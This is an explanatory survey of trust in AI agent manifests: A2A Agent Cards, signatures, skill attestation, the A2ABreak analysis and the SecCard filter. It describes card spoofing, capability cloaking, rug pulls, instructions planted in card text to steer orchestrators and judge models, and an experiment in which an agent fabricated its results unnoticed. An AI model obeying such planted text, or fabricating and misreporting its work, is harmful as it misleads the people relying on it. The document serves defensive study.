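# Forged manifests and the problem of initial trust in systems where AI agents declare their own capabilities

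## What agents declare about themselves and why others cannot rely on it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The term has no settled definition, and this working definition roughly follows the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, often built by other companies. They find these agents through manifests, which are machine-readable files that list an agent's name, its abilities and the access it needs. In A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol for delegation between agents that Google released in April 2025, this file is called the Agent Card. In MCP (Model Context Protocol), the open standard through which agents find and call tools, each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs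 and outputs.

Suppose a company wants a supplier contract reviewed. Its orchestrator, the agent that divides up the job and chooses other agents for the parts, finds three candidates in a public registry, none of which it has worked with before. All three manifests list contract review as a skill, in nearly the same words. One agent runs on a strong model that its publisher has tested on hundreds of contracts. Another runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which, a flaw its publisher has never noticed. The third was built to collect confidential contracts.

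*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that asks a cheap model to summarise indemnification clauses. Within seconds, the model returns a tidy summary that is wrong. There is no error message or timeout, so the planner copies the summary into the final document.

In exchanges like these, the orchestrator is the relying party, the one that acts on the claim. If the claim is false, the loss falls on the orchestrator's principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that answers for it. Each candidate has a principal too, but the orchestrator may have no reliable way to identify it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how the orchestrator fetches an Agent Card, passes its free text to a language model and decides whether to call the agent, all without human review. According to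 Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the weakness arose because declarations that developers designed for discovery and routing have since become the basis for trust.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Engineers use the word "capability" for two different things. A competence claim states that an agent can do something well, such as review contracts. A permission claim states what access an agent needs or will use, such as reading one folder. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for A2A, uses the word for the functions that an agent offers to others. *AgentBound* (2025), which proposes a manifest for MCP servers, uses it for permissions, such as permission to run processor capture the screen.

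*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents from different organisations, has both senses in one design. Skills are "capability modules", while an agent's "capability boundary" is the set of permissions that it may hold. The protocol rejects any manifest whose required permissions fall outside the boundary, so that every accepted manifest satisfies

required permissions ⊆ capability boundary.

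The paper concludes that an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess. That follows for permissions but not for competence. An agent with permission to open a contract passes the check even if it reads contracts badly, unless the issuer of its credentials happened to test how well it reads them.

Most manifest formats include almost no information about competence. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest for a file-handling tool, with entries for identity and version, operations, requested permissions, expiry time and the publisher's signature, but none for how well the tool works. Mittal finds the same gap in A2A cards and MCP tool descriptions, which have no field for how often a call returns a correct result.

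A dishonest publisher has reason to overstate what an agent can do, so that it is chosen for work, and to understate what it can access, so that it is approved. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes an attacker who takes over a single agent and gives it a card with wildly exaggerated abilities in order to draw all the traffic through it. On understated access, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 malicious skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found that 115 of them (73.2%) had features that nobody could infer from their public documentation. Because the sample contained only malicious skills, the figure does not indicate how often ordinary publishers leave features out of their documentation.

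A relying party also needs different evidence to detect each lie. Asking the agent to review a contract with known faults may expose an exaggerated skill. Hidden access can go unnoticed however many contracts the agent reviews well, and is found only when someone inspects the code or monitors what the software accesses. For this sort of reason, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) has a delegator match skills when it assigns a task and grant permissions separately, according to the risk.

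### How a manifest comes to be false

Published work has no agreed term for deceptive manifests in general and usually names particular varieties instead. "Manifest forgery" can serve as the general term, though the file itself may be genuine and only its contents false.

An impostor can publish a manifest in someone else's name, an attack Li and colleagues call AgentCard spoofing. The attacker registers a card that fits the required format and differs only subtly from the legitimate one, so tasks meant for the real agent go to the attacker's address. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a more serious variant, in which the attacker breaks into a legitimate domain and replaces the card there. The intruder then benefits from any trust the organisation had earned, including a place on a list of approved suppliers.

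An attacker can also alter a genuine manifest before it reaches the reader, either on the network or in a registry that keeps copies. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) groups this with impersonation under "spoofing in discovery mechanisms". It finds that one protocol, ACP, is vulnerable to such spoofing when the manifests in a registry lack digital signatures.

An authentic file with false contents is harder to deal with, because its publisher really did write it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues speak of skill deception when a card advertises skills that are misleading, exaggerated or fundamentally different from what the agent does. The capability cloaking of Li and colleagues is closer to an omission: the card lists harmless functions, and the software behind it has others. They define it with sets. If U_decl is the set of functions on the card and U_act the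 set that the agent actually has, cloaking occurs when

U_act \ U_decl ≠ ∅,

in other words when at least one real function is missing from the card. The reverse difference, U_decl \ U_act, would contain skills that the agent advertises and lacks altogether. Neither expression catches the cheap contract reviewer. It does review contracts, badly, so contract review belongs to both sets. Competence is a matter of degree, and a list of functions has no room for degrees.

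A manifest can also become false after someone approves it. When the change is malicious, it is usually called a rug pull, and *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs with first proposing the attack for MCP tools. *ETDI* (2025) defines it as a provider's malicious change to a tool's functions, data access or permission requirements after the user has consented. In its example, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool, and the provider then modifies it, still under the label v1.0, to search the Documents folder for financial keywords and upload the files it finds. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) applies the term to agents as well as tools.

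*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes variants in which a provider swaps the description after a security review or adds a back door behind an unchanged interface. The back door cannot be detected from the manifest, which stays the same. A manifest can also become inaccurate without malice. Mittal uses "drift" for the case where a provider updates the model behind an agent, changing the agent's reliability but not its advertisement.

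Honest error is another source of false claims, perhaps a very common one, and it leaves the company with the bad contract review no better off than forgery would. Tomašev and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were overconfident even when factually incorrect, and Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, warn that agents built on such models may "hallucinate competence" when they describe themselves. Mittal calls the resulting failure "confident-wrong", a fluent, well-formed and incorrect answer with no sign of doubt. According to Mittal, a second opinion is of limited help because models that share training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a large majority of them can be wrong together.

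### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. If someone changes one character of the file, the hash changes. An orchestrator that stored a manifest's hash at approval can later recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed. The hash does not show who wrote the file, since anyone can compute one.

A digital signature provides the evidence of authorship that an unsigned file lacks. The publisher holds two matching keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives out. A program computes the signature from the file and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches this exact file and came from the holder of the private key.

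This leaves open whose key it is. To settle that, an issuer signs a certificate that ties the public key to a name, usually until an expiry date. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) gives a similar role to a "trust root", an organisation that vouches for agents and publishes its verification keys at a fixed web address, each with its dates of validity. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, adds a hash of the agent's skills manifest to the certificate, so that any change of tools invalidates the certificate.

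With these devices the orchestrator could detect tampering. It could also tell an impostor's manifest from that of the well-tested agent, but only if it knew which name to look for, since an impostor with a lookalike name can validly sign its own card. The devices would not help against the cheap model or the collector of contracts, whose publishers can sign genuine manifests with their own keys. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues likewise note that a correctly signed A2A card may still contain deceptive claims.

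A third-party attestation is a signed statement by someone other than the agent that a claim about the agent is true. It comes closer to what the orchestrator needs, but others then need a reason to believe the attester. Mittal proposes that attesters publish a signed record of a test that others can run again, which would make attesters more like notaries than judges. He concedes that some abilities are not easy to test twice, and for those the orchestrator must still rely on someone's word.

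### The bootstrap problem

People usually settle this sort of doubt by asking how earlier jobs went. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. They define trust as a delegator's degree of belief that the agent can carry out a task within its constraints. An agent with a good history may still fall short of what a high-stakes task demands. Some systems express this belief as a trust score and compare it with a threshold before granting access.

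The bootstrap problem is the difficulty of setting a trust level for an agent before there is any record of its behaviour. If the starting level is too low, a good newcomer never gets the first job it needs to build a record. Setting it too high lets an agent win contracts through false claims. The problem also makes false manifests more dangerous, because an orchestrator could use past results to discount an exaggerated manifest, but a newcomer has only its self-description.

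Mittal formalizes why a caller can learn little from that self-description. Let rᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that agent i returns a correct result on some class of tasks, and let aᵢ be its advertised capability. In current protocols, aᵢ is a single bit, since a skill is either listed or not, and the caller observes aᵢ but never rᵢ. Suppose half the agents listing contract review are right 95% of the time and the other half 60%. An orchestrator that cannot tell them apart should expect 77.5% accuracy from any of them, and will pay accordingly. The careful publisher pays for testing and a better model but earns the same fee as the careless one.

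Mittal then draws on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the "market for lemons", in which good sellers withdraw or stop investing, average quality falls, buyers lower their expectations, and more good sellers leave. Delegation chains make the damage worse. If three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is correct only about 61% of the time (0.85³).

The argument is theoretical, and Mittal reports no measurements from a working market of agents. It is strongest where the buyer cannot judge the goods even after delivery. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegator can check some code or a mathematical proof automatically and so needs little trust in whoever produced it, while open-ended research calls for a trusted delegatee or expensive oversight. Contract review looks more like research, since checking the review properly means reading the contract.

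Language-model agents seem to compensate for a partner's missing record by checking its work when they can. In the puzzle games of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), an agent could spend a coin to verify a partner's answer, or save the coin and risk a fatal mistake. Agents checked a partner with no history far more often than one that had been reliably correct, and a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. To rule out that the agents had merely got better at the puzzles, the study compared each model with a version of itself that carried no summary from earlier games, and this version checked far more often. However, a check in the games always cost one coin, while an orchestrator with a sixty-page contract would need far more resources to check an agent's work. *AgentValve* (2026) instead charges the newcomer a non-refundable fee for its first link of trust, which discourages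 throwaway identities but does not show whether the agent can read a contract.

### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong distinguish six grounds on which one agent might trust another. A brief is a signed credential, typically from a third party, that attests to an agent's identity, ability or compliance with some standard. A claim is the agent's description of itself without outside verification, as on an Agent Card. Proof is cryptographic or formal evidence of what an agent did or what state it is in, including hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a report of the software it has loaded. Stake is money that an agent or its principal deposits and forfeits on proven misconduct. Reputation is built from other parties' feedback, and a Sybil attacker can inflate it by creating many identities that praise one another. Constraint means technical limits on what an agent can do or access,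 whatever its intentions.

In these terms, all three contract reviewers have offered a claim, and it remains a claim even if the publisher signs it. On its first day, a newcomer could add a brief, a stake or a proof of which code it runs, but not a reputation. Hu and Rong list this "cold-start problem" among the weaknesses of reputation systems. They conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and would rely mainly on proof and stake for high-impact actions. Both have gaps that matter to the company with the contract. An agent can prove that it ran a program faithfully even if the program is poor, and a stake deters only misconduct that somebody can detect.

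Constraint works differently from the rest, and Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. If an orchestrator removes the names and prices from a contract before sending it out, an agent that collects contracts can do less harm with it. But the orchestrator still cannot tell which of the three reviews to use.

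## What a signature proves about an A2A Agent Card

An orchestrator has little besides the Agent Card to go on before it gives work to an A2A agent it has never used. A publisher can sign this card, and version 1.0 of the protocol, which the project froze in March 2026, specifies how to compute and check the signature. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) is a developer guide to this version. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that has housed A2A since August 2026, published the guide.

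### The card and its skill entries

The publisher places the card at a fixed path on the agent's domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json, where any client can look for it. A registry or a local settings file can also supply it. The card uses JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count 14 fields in version 1.0, and a publisher must fill in eight: the agent's name, a description, a version number, the interfaces at which it accepts work, its "capabilities", default input formats, default output formats and skills. The optional fields include the publishing organisation, the login methods and the signatures.

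The "capabilities" field uses that word in a further sense, for protocol features such as streaming, in which an agent sends updates while it works. A client can quickly catch a false entry by asking for the feature. Claims of competence are in the skills field and are harder to check. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists an id, a name, a description and tags as the required parts of each skill, and the publisher may add sample requests. According to Ghumare, routing agents read the skills field when they decide whether to send an agent any work, so the sample requests are more like advertising copy than documentation.

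Suppose a hospital wants its discharge summaries coded, which means translating each diagnosis into the standard codes used in billing. It finds a firm whose card has this skill entry:

```json
{
  "id": "icd10-coding",
  "name": "Medical coding",
  "description": "Assigns ICD-10 codes to discharge summaries.",
  "tags": ["medical", "billing"]
}
```

The firm runs a general-purpose chatbot and has never tried it on a medical record. It can still publish the entry, because the format lets the publisher write any text in all four parts.

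### From the card to the result

The hospital's orchestrator fetches the card, and a language model picks the firm's agent based on the card's description. Ordinary code then selects the first interface on the card's ordered list that the orchestrator supports, logs in by the method the card specifies if it requires a login, and sends a message with the discharge summaries.

The agent can answer immediately with a single message. For longer work it opens a task, which has an ID and a state. The task starts as submitted, moves to working, and may pause while the agent waits for more information or for authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent returns the product, here a file of billing codes, as what the protocol calls an artifact. Unless the orchestrator asks otherwise, its original call stays open until the task ends or pauses.

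The "completed" state is also the agent's own claim. In Ghumare's sample server, the agent's code sets this state once it has produced some text. The hospital therefore gets both the file of codes and the "completed" label from the firm, and no protocol message would reveal that the codes are wrong.

### How a publisher signs and a client checks

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON card with different field order or spacing. The documentation of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a code library that connects another agent system to A2A, gives the example of Rust and Python tools that order fields differently. Unless both use a common form, a signature made with one would fail when checked with the other.

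So the signer begins by putting the card into a canonical form. It leaves out any signatures already on the card, since a signature cannot cover itself, and drops fields that merely hold default values unless the protocol requires them. It then applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet standard that sorts the field names, removes the spacing between them and fixes how to write numbers and text. The skill entry above becomes a single line:

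```
{"description":"Assigns ICD-10 codes to discharge summaries.","id":"icd10-coding","name":"Medical coding","tags":["medical","billing"]}
```

Next the signer writes a short protected header. In the sample code that Ghumare gives, the header contains "alg", the signature algorithm; "typ", the type of object; "kid", the name of the key; and "jku", a web address from which a client can download the matching public key. The header is "protected" because the signature covers it along with the card, so nobody can quietly change the algorithm or the key's name. The signer encodes both pieces in base64url, which represents any bytes as ordinary characters, and joins them with a full stop:

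signing input = base64url(protected header) + "." + base64url(canonical card)

The private key and this input yield the signature. The publisher adds it to the card's signatures field together with the header.

To check the card, a client reads the header and gets the public key from its own store or from the address in "jku". It then removes the signatures from its copy of the card, rebuilds the canonical form and the signing input, and uses the key to check the signature against that input. The A2A Python SDK raises one error when a card has no signature and a different one when it finds no valid signature.

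A signature check can fail even when no attacker is involved. A2A adds a step to the general canonicalization standard that drops default values, and a programmer can easily miss it. A library that keeps an empty field computes different bytes from the signer and rejects a genuine card.

Most of this procedure is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that publishers "may" sign their cards, which in internet specifications means a free choice, and that clients "should" verify signatures when present, which means a strong recommendation. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and its *Card Signing* documentation describes signing and verifying as independent settings that a developer has to switch on separately. The key address in the header is also optional.

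If a client verifies signatures only "when present", an attacker who alters a card in transit can bypass the check simply by deleting the signature. The client will then treat the card as an ordinary unsigned one. A client could refuse all unsigned cards, but that would also shut out honest publishers who never signed.

### A valid signature on a false skill

The firm now signs its card, including the invented skill, and the hospital's client runs every check it can. The card has the required fields, and the skill entry has its four parts. The client finds the key named in the signature's header, rebuilds the signing input, and verifies the signature. If the hospital keeps a list of accepted publishers and the firm is on it, that check passes too.

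Suppose someone on the network changes one character in the description, turning "ICD-10" into "ICD-11", the next edition of the coding standard. The card is still well formed, and the client finds the same key because the header has not changed. But the canonical line now contains a 1 where the firm signed a 0, so the signing input differs, the signature fails verification, and the client rejects the card. Extra line breaks between the fields would not cause this failure, because the canonical form removes them, but an extra space inside the description would.

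In a third variant, an impostor copies the firm's card, replaces the address for incoming work with its own, and signs the altered card with its own key.

| Check by the hospital's client | Firm signs a false skill | One character changes in transit | Impostor alters the address and signs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields are present | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Card has a signature | Pass | Pass | Pass |
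| Client finds a key | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the client follows the address in the header |
| Signature fits card and key | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Key belongs to an accepted publisher | Pass, if the firm is on the list | Not reached | **Fail**, if the client keeps such a list |

The client therefore rejects one card over a one-digit difference but accepts the card that lists an invented skill. The signature check is working as intended in both cases, because it verifies a card's wording, not whether its claims are true.

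### Whose key it is

The impostor's card fails only at the last check in the table, and A2A leaves that check to the client's operator. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists what the operator's policy must cover: which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when somebody revokes a key or card. Ghumare likewise advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they would delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

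The sample header in Ghumare's guide gives a key address on what looks like the agent's own domain. A client that trusts this address learns that whoever signed the card also controls a file on that domain. This adds little at first contact. A client that fetched the card from the same domain over HTTPS already had evidence that the card came from there, and an intruder who has taken over the site could replace the key file along with the card.

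A signature is more useful when a registry has stored a copy of the card, because the client can then check the copy without relying on the registry's honesty. It also helps a client that remembers an agent's key from earlier dealings notice if the key changes. But a new agent has no earlier dealings with the client, so the bootstrap problem applies to its key as much as to its declared skills.

### What A2ABreak found in the specification

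*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, tests whether these weaknesses come from careless software by looking for attacks that remain possible when every party, including the attacker, complies fully with A2A 1.0. Full compliance here means that each party meets every "must" and "should" in the specification and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. The attacker logs in properly, sends only valid messages and cannot break cryptography.

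They used language models to turn the specification into 929 structured statements, which they checked against the original wording. Most of the statements define data fields. From the 283 that describe a change of state, they built a finite-state machine, which lists the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. After they removed duplicates, it had 37 states and 76 transitions. A language model then searched the state machine for attacks. For each candidate attack, the team required a path through the state machine, a security property that the path violates, and a missing element of the protocol that would have prevented the attack. People checked the work between stages.

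Five runs produced 17 distinct candidates. An automated review rejected one, and the first three authors checked the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four that existing rules already prevent. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15), so about one in four was a false alarm. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. At this precision, that score implies 100% recall, so recall can cover only flaws among the candidates, and the number of flaws the search missed is unknown.

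For comparison, the team gave a strong language model the specification without the map. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same review, mostly because the specification already forbids them. The map seems to help a good deal, but the 11 confirmed findings still depend on the judgement of the people who built the system.

Nine of the findings concern later stages of an exchange. In one, a client that learns the identifier of another client's conversation can add a task to it and receive answers based on that client's data. In another, the original user's identity is lost when one agent passes work to the next, so a dishonest agent in the middle of the chain can collect login credentials meant for someone else. Lotfi and colleagues consider these two the most severe and reported them to the project, whose steering committee is working with them on changes. The other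 seven include tasks that wait forever and agents that delegate to each other in a circle.

Two findings concern the discovery stage, when the client reads the card. The paper lists a gap in the trust model for signing keys, which could allow spoofing and lead to a loss of confidentiality. It does not work through an attack, but the table above shows how an impostor could carry one out. Even if every card is signed, the protocol does not specify which keys to trust.

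The paper's other finding is that skill claims are unattested. In its example, a compliant but malicious agent advertises a skill in a sensitive field. A client selects the agent based on that claim, logs in and sends it confidential data. The agent copies the data and returns made-up results, which other agents may then build on. The protocol never produces an error because it cannot distinguish real work from fabrication.

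The false-alarm rate hardly matters for this finding, because anyone can confirm it by reading the skill format. It is more debatable whether the finding is a vulnerability. Lotfi and colleagues reserve that term for cases that violate a security goal stated in the specification, and they do not identify the goal that false skills violate. A defender of A2A could reply that the protocol never guaranteed that skills would be checked. That reply leaves the checking to someone else, and the hospital's records are exposed either way.

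### Third-party skill attestation

Lotfi and colleagues propose to give that job to outside attesters. An agent could choose to attach a signed attestation to a skill entry. The attestation would bind together the skill, the agent's identity, a signing key and a period of validity. Before delegating a task that its own policy treats as sensitive, a client would have to find and verify a valid attestation. The client would have to take the attester's key from its trust anchors, which are keys the operator has chosen and installed in advance, and ignore any key address that the card supplies.

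In the hospital's case, the operator might install the key of a professional body for medical coders. That body would test the agent on discharge summaries whose correct codes it already has, and sign an attestation if the results were good enough. The firm could not use a competitor's attestation, because it would name another agent. It also could not invent an attester, because the hospital's client would not have that attester's key. A capable newcomer could obtain an attestation before its first job, so the scheme partly solves the bootstrap problem. It would still need an examiner that hospitals already trust, and presumably somebody would have to pay for the examination.

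The proposal does not define what an attester must test, and a sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026), a scheme for agent identities, shows why this matters. An issuer signs the credential after assessing the agent. It lists a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a general benchmark for agents, with a link to the full report and a hash of the dataset. That score is the plain average of four others, which range from 0.68 for operating a computer system to 0.89 for lateral thinking. A hospital would learn from the credential that someone had tested the agent, but none of the four scores measures medical coding.

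What a signature proves also depends on who signs. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, the trust root that vouches for an agent's abilities also runs the agent's infrastructure or delegates that work. The trust root may therefore be the agent's own principal, in which case its signature adds no outside opinion. In *InterSAGE*, a skill package's author signs the manifest, and the agent adds its own signature to show that it holds the package. The hospital would then have evidence that the firm had installed medical-coding software, but not that the software codes records correctly.

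Lotfi and colleagues tested their remedy, skill attestation, by modelling it in Alloy, a tool that searches small versions of a system for any case that breaks a stated rule. Alloy found such a case when the model had only A2A's existing protections, but found none once the team added skill attestation. This is good evidence that the check closes the gap in the protocol's logic, at least within the cases Alloy explored. The model does not cover whether an examiner's test was any good. The team checked remedies for shared conversations and lost identities in a similar way, but did not check one for the gap in trust for card-signing keys.

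An attestation does not cover run-time behaviour, a limit the paper acknowledges. The firm could pass the examination with an expensive model and switch to a cheap one the next day, while the attestation stayed valid until its expiry date. It could also code the records perfectly and sell them. A shorter validity period would limit the damage from a switch but require more frequent examinations, and hardware attestation could show which software is running. Neither measure would show what happens to the hospital's records after the agent has read them.

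### Why the protocol leaves the question open

This is partly by design. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* adopts a principle called opaque execution, which lets agents work together based on their declared capabilities without having to reveal their plans or tools. In its introduction to the protocol's code, the A2A Project defends this opacity because it improves security and protects intellectual property. Competing companies would probably not connect their agents on other terms. A client therefore sees the card, the messages, the state of its task and the result.

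Opacity explains the lack of a run-time check better than it explains the lack of attestations. An examiner can test whether an agent codes records correctly by giving it records, without seeing its inner workings. Opacity makes it harder to check whether the agent also keeps copies of those records, because that requires access to the code or the machine.

The other open matter is the registry, which could act as an attester by examining agents before listing them. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes catalogues for single companies or teams and public marketplaces, but it defines no standard interface for them and mentions one only as possible future work. Ghumare found this still unsettled in version 1.0, so organisations with many agents have to build or buy their own index. A common interface would make it easier to move between catalogues, but would not by itself require them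 to test agents before listing them.

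## A survey of public Agent Cards and attempts to screen out false ones

An orchestrator can look for signs of deception in an Agent Card even if nobody has examined the agent itself. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SecCard, a filter that checks a card before the orchestrator acts on it. They also surveyed the public web to see what kinds of cards such a filter would receive.

### 310 cards from 36.1 million domains

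The survey covered 36.1 million registered domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Probing each domain for an Agent Card yielded 310 unique valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. A card counted as valid if it had all eight fields that A2A 1.0 requires.

The number of agents that publish some sort of card is probably higher. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) reports that most of the cards he found while building a directory do not conform to the protocol. SecCard's schema check would have discarded those. The survey also could not cover cards in private company catalogues.

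Two annotators independently read all 310 cards and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of them (96.8%). This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the cards are plainly harmless. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 83.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ 0.80

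The annotators agreed well, though not perfectly, which would have meant a kappa of 1. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious, and they settled them by discussion. The final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The malicious card advertises a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. Its description is mostly ordinary marketing, including a claimed accuracy of 94.7%, but one sentence is an instruction to make Einstein the top recommendation for tools of its kind. A person would probably skim past this as a boast, but a language model choosing an agent may follow it. This is a mild case of prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that a model is supposed to read only as information. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give no evidence that Einstein steals data or lacks the skills it lists, so the only malicious card in the survey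 may be no worse than a pushy advertisement.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues drew on the survey and on earlier work about prompt injection to list ten manipulations, which they group by purpose.

| Purpose | Manipulation | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Get selected | Indirect injection | Writes explicit commands to the orchestrator into the card |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated claims, unsupported figures or flattering comparisons |
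| | Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the security filter and asks for a favourable verdict |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Lists skills that are misleading, exaggerated or unlike what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless singly but are dangerous in combination |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that do not fit the agent's stated purpose, such as money transfers by a weather agent |
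| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike characters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | Buries the manipulation in a mass of harmless text |
| | URL pivot | Supplies a deceptive address, so that work goes somewhere unintended |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing, vague or contradictory to hinder analysis |

Attackers mostly use the evasion techniques to achieve the other goals. For example, an attacker might use lookalike characters to hide a command. A single card can combine several manipulations.

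### What false cards achieve in experiments

In April 2025, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* warned that a forged Agent Card could hijack tasks and extract data. Several teams have since tested forged cards on working models.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested how much the wording of a card matters when it contains no commands at all. They took the selection step from a sample A2A system and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for 106 flight-booking requests. Among the candidates were a ticketing agent and a duplicate with a different address. In four trials, they varied how the competing cards described the same service:

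| Difference between the two cards | Card that the models preferred | How often they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name is three times as long | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description repeats its text three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description is positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| Both descriptions are similar in tone | The slightly more positive one | 84% |

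The long name backfired, but the attacker could win most of the work by pasting the same description three times, which adds no information. The comparison between positive and negative descriptions is less informative, since hardly any honest publisher would criticise its own agent. The trial with similar tones is closer to real competition, and the slightly more enthusiastic description still won 84% of the choices. Qiao and colleagues do not mention shuffling the order of the cards. The order could matter, because a model might favour the first of two near-identical entries.

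Li and colleagues used a harder test for their benchmark, A2ASecBench. A model saw one genuine card and a set of lookalikes, each altered in one small detail, such as a Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic one that looks the same. The attack succeeded if the model failed to pick the genuine card. The main experiment used ten lookalikes per case, with 100 cases each for travel, healthcare and finance. Averaged over five models, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time in each field.

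That figure needs a comparison with guesswork. A random choice among k + 1 cards misses the genuine one k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 91% when k is ten. The models therefore did somewhat better than chance, though not by much. In a follow-up with fewer lookalikes they did no better than chance:

| Lookalikes (k) | Attack success | Failure rate of a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
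| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The table supports the finding that the models could barely tell the cards apart. Most of the rise from 76% to 95% occurs because there are more wrong answers to choose from, though Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a few more spoofed entries make discovery fail almost every time.

It is less clear how much harm would follow. Only one of the nine alterations in the published instructions for making lookalikes changes the agent's address. A client that picked a card with any of the other eight would still send its task to the genuine agent's address. Under one of the two published prompts, the choosing model only has to pick a card that can do the task, and most of the lookalikes meet that requirement as well as the original does.

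To study capability cloaking, where an agent's software does things its card omits, Li and colleagues built a system from the A2A project's official samples. A host agent assigned work to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team then gave one remote agent hidden behaviour but kept its card harmless. The agent made up its results, inflated every number by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and added a banner to its output labelling the data as fabricated.

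The system did not notice the fraud in any trial. Its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. These losses of 20% to 32% are roughly what one would expect if the work was split evenly and a third of it became worthless. A subtler fraud would presumably be even harder to notice. Li and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used safety filter, but only against four other attacks in their benchmark, so the experiment does not show whether the filter would help against false cards.

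Card poisoning is more direct, because the attacker writes instructions into the card's free text and relies on the host's model to follow them. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) showed in a controlled testbed that manipulated cards can redirect orchestrators to an attacker's address, and evaluated ways of detecting such cards. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates a related attack, in which the host sends booking and payment details to an outside address. This single vendor demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would. LevelBlue's card with exaggerated abilities is also a proof of concept, and LevelBlue gives no success rate for it.

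### How SecCard screens a card

SecCard begins with a schema check that discards any file missing one of the eight required fields. The check removes error pages and unrelated data but would not stop a competent attacker.

The software then applies a set of fixed rules. It converts lookalike characters to their Latin equivalents and searches for seven warning signs: commands, boasts about ranking, references to sensitive actions such as moving funds, suspicious addresses, hidden characters, unusually long text, and skills that do not fit the description. To find mismatched skills, it compares their distinctive words with those in the agent's description, so a weather agent that offers money transfers would stand out. Each sign adds points, and the software labels a card benign if the total is below 3, suspicious from 3 to 7, and malicious at 8 or more. No language model reads the card at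 this stage, so a hidden command cannot influence the result.

The last layer is a judge, a separate language model that checks the card's meaning and intent. It receives the fields that affect an orchestrator's choice, inside markers that label them as untrusted. The judge has no tools or memory, so if a card manipulates it, the direct result is a wrong verdict rather than a stolen file. The software truncates the input at 6 kilobytes, which leaves more than 95% of the surveyed cards complete. An attacker might place a manipulation beyond that limit, where the orchestrator would read it but the judge would not, though the rule on overlong text could catch this.

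The layers gave different results for the Einstein card. It passed the schema check, but the fixed rules marked it as suspicious because of its superlatives and unsupported accuracy figure. The language-model judges classified the sentence about the top recommendation as an attempt to steer the choice and labelled the card malicious.

### Nine judges on three sets of cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges, all with the same prompt. They report results only for the judge alone, so it is unclear how much the fixed rules would add.

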